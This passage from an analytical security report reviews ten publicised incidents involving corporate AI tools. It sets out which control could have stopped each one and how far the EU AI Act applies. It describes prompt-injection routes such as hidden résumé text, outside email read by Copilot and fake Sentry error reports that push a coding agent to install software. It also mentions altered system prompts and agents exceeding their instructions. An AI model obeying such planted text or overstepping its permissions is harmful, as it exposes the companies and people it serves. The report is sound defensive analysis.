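Chatbots and assistants collect information that companies previously had no reason to store together. Some of the Sears recordings ran for hours and captured household noise after the call had ended. A customer who booked a repair through a web form would have left only an address and a description of the fault. At Bain, the reachable conversations included questions that employees of consumer brands had asked about their competitors. Email servers have long held sensitive messages too, so the difference is one of degree. But an assistant becomes more useful the more it can read, and companies often keep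 the conversations to train or check it. They could reduce the risk by deleting old conversations on a schedule.

Editable instructions are a more distinctive problem. An intruder who falsified a salary figure in BCG's data warehouse would mislead the people who used that figure, but one who changed Lilli's system prompt at McKinsey could have affected every answer it gave. D'Angelo points out that nobody then has to trick the model, because the surrounding system gives it the altered instructions.

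It would also complicate the cleanup. Wharton advises that, after a break-in, companies ask whether anyone altered the model's behavior and whether they need to recheck its earlier answers. At Lilli's published rate of 500,000 prompts a month, a change that went unnoticed for two weeks would leave more than 200,000 answers to review. But the evidence for this danger is thin, because it comes from a single case in which nobody is known to have changed a prompt.

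Standing access to other systems is much less specific to AI, because companies connected their software with long-lived tokens well before they had chatbots. AI gives them a reason to connect more of it. Criminals also now use stolen cloud credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense, a practice known as "LLMjacking". According to Martin, within about four and a half hours of the October release of LiteLLM, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models each account could run.

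The only new element is that strangers can try to direct a company's software through text. Anyone could always email a company or send its Sentry project an error report, but now a model that can take actions may read what they send.

### Who could have stopped each attack

A single control would have broken the chain in every case, though often not the same company's control.

| Case | Control | Who could have applied it |
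|---|---|---|
| McHire | Check that the account may manage the restaurant a record belongs to | Vendor (Paradox) |
| Jack & Jill | Turn off test mode on the live login service | Vendor (Jack & Jill) |
| Lilli | Require a login at every endpoint | McKinsey, as vendor and deployer |
| X Portal | Require a login at the database endpoint | BCG, as vendor and deployer |
| Pyxis | Keep passwords out of code sent to browsers | Bain, as vendor and deployer |
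| Mercor | Keep publishing tokens out of the scanner's reach | Library maintainer (LiteLLM) |
| Drift | Accept the token only from Drift's known internet addresses | Deployer |
| Résumés | Discard text that doesn't appear on the page | Vendor of the screening software |
| Copilot | Keep email from outside the company out of Copilot's searches | Vendor (Microsoft) |
| Sentry | Run the coding agent where it can't install unapproved software | Deployer |

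These controls would have stopped the attacks as they happened, though a determined attacker might have found another route.

In four cases, the vendor that supplied the system managed the relevant security control. McDonald's could not add the missing check to Paradox's software, but it could have asked Paradox to demonstrate that one restaurant's account couldn't open another's records, which would have required no access to the code. It could also have insisted that Paradox delete old applications, so that any fault would expose fewer people. Both requests are more specific than asking for a security certificate, which Paradox already had.

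The deployer has more control when it connects the parts itself. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber recommends human approval, separate logs, and a separate account for every AI agent, with permissions that last only for the task. Cragg was writing about agents that exceed their instructions, but these limits also apply when a stranger has planted the instructions. If the programmer's agent can't install packages, neither its own mistake nor a fake error report can cause it to install one.

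Evgeny Zaretskov, the security chief of the software company SOFTSWISS, tells ITPro that accountability "does not disappear because an organization used an AI agent". The organization chose the system, connected it and decided what it was allowed to do. This fits a firm that links a coding agent to Sentry, but it is harder to apply to a small restaurant owner who used McHire because the franchise offered it.

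Maintainers of free libraries are the least able to carry responsibility, although their mistakes can affect the most companies. Mercor could have protected itself from the March attack by pinning an earlier version of LiteLLM, but every other user would have had to do the same. LiteLLM's maintainers could have protected all users at once by keeping the project's tokens away from the scanner. Users pay nothing for the library and have little power to demand this.

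### The EU's cybersecurity duty for recruitment tools

The European Union's AI Act will make part of this responsibility a legal duty. The Act classes AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It covers ordinary faults as well as attacks specific to AI, such as inputs designed to make a model err.

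The duty falls mainly on the provider, which is usually the vendor. A deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. This division would suit the McHire case, where only Paradox could fix the endpoint.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. Vendors that handle applicants' data in the EU must already protect it under the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers a leak of personal data more clearly than it covers a hidden sentence that moves one applicant above another.

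Article 15 would apply to at most four of the ten cases, and only where the systems were offered or used in the EU. It would clearly cover software that scores résumés, and probably Jack & Jill's matching and Mercor's hiring platform. It would cover McHire if Olivia's personality test counts as evaluating candidates. It would not cover an assistant for consultants, a sales chatbot or a tool for tracking software errors, because these are not high-risk in normal use. The Act also requires component suppliers to help vendors comply, but exempts most free and open-source components from that duty, so it would do little to prevent another attack like the one on LiteLLM.

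"Appropriate" also leaves much to interpretation. Paradox had passed two recognized audits and paid for penetration tests before anyone tried the password "123456". A regulator that accepts audit and test reports as proof of compliance would probably have found nothing wrong with McHire in May 2025.

### How far the pattern can be generalized

Ten publicized cases can't show how often each failure occurs. Four come from CodeWall, and six from companies that sell security products, if Aim Security and Tenet are included. Such companies publish successful attacks and have little reason to write about failed ones.

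CodeWall's cases are also not independent. After the McKinsey test, CodeWall gave its agent the results and the response to them, and asked which organizations were likely to have the same problems. CodeWall says that by the time the agent reached Bain, it "already knew what to look for". Because the agent was searching for companies with open endpoints and SQL injection, the similar faults it found at three consultancies are weaker evidence about consultancies in general than they seem.

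Without CodeWall's cases, the count for missing checks falls from five to one, while the count for untrusted text treated as instruction stays at three. The share of cases in which nobody deceived a model falls from seven in ten to three in six. Excessive permissions still appear in half of the remaining cases, so that finding depends less on CodeWall.

Undisclosed cases could shift the picture in either direction. Mercor confirmed its breach the day after Lapsus$ advertised the data, and a company in its position might never have disclosed a breach if the attackers had kept quiet. Successful prompt injections may be especially likely to go unnoticed. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that the March attack on LiteLLM affected 2,500 organizations. CloudSEK reconstructed this figure from signs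 of exposure and says it needs independent verification. Even if only one in a hundred lost data, there would be about 25 victims, and very few have come forward.

Public incident databases are of limited help because they draw on the same reports. The AI Incident Database's only source for its Lilli entry is CodeWall's own article. The entry also names AI as the main cause, although the failure was a missing login rather than a fault in Lilli's model. The OECD's monitor counts Lilli as an AI incident partly because CodeWall attacked it with an AI agent. A count of AI failures based on these entries would wrongly include Lilli.

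Evidence from outside the ten cases mostly suggests that attackers get in by ordinary means. PYMNTS argued in April 2026 that few of the year's prominent incidents could be called "AI attacks". OWASP's comparison of its risk ranking with recorded incidents supports the same conclusion. Attackers exploited a SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's gateway within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. They needed no credentials, and the flaw affected the default configuration.

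This evidence supports the view that criminals still mostly use stolen keys and old software faults to attack companies that run AI. It is weaker evidence of how long that will last, because criminals have had decades to develop tools for SQL injection and stolen passwords, while many companies have only recently let agents read outsiders' text and act on it.
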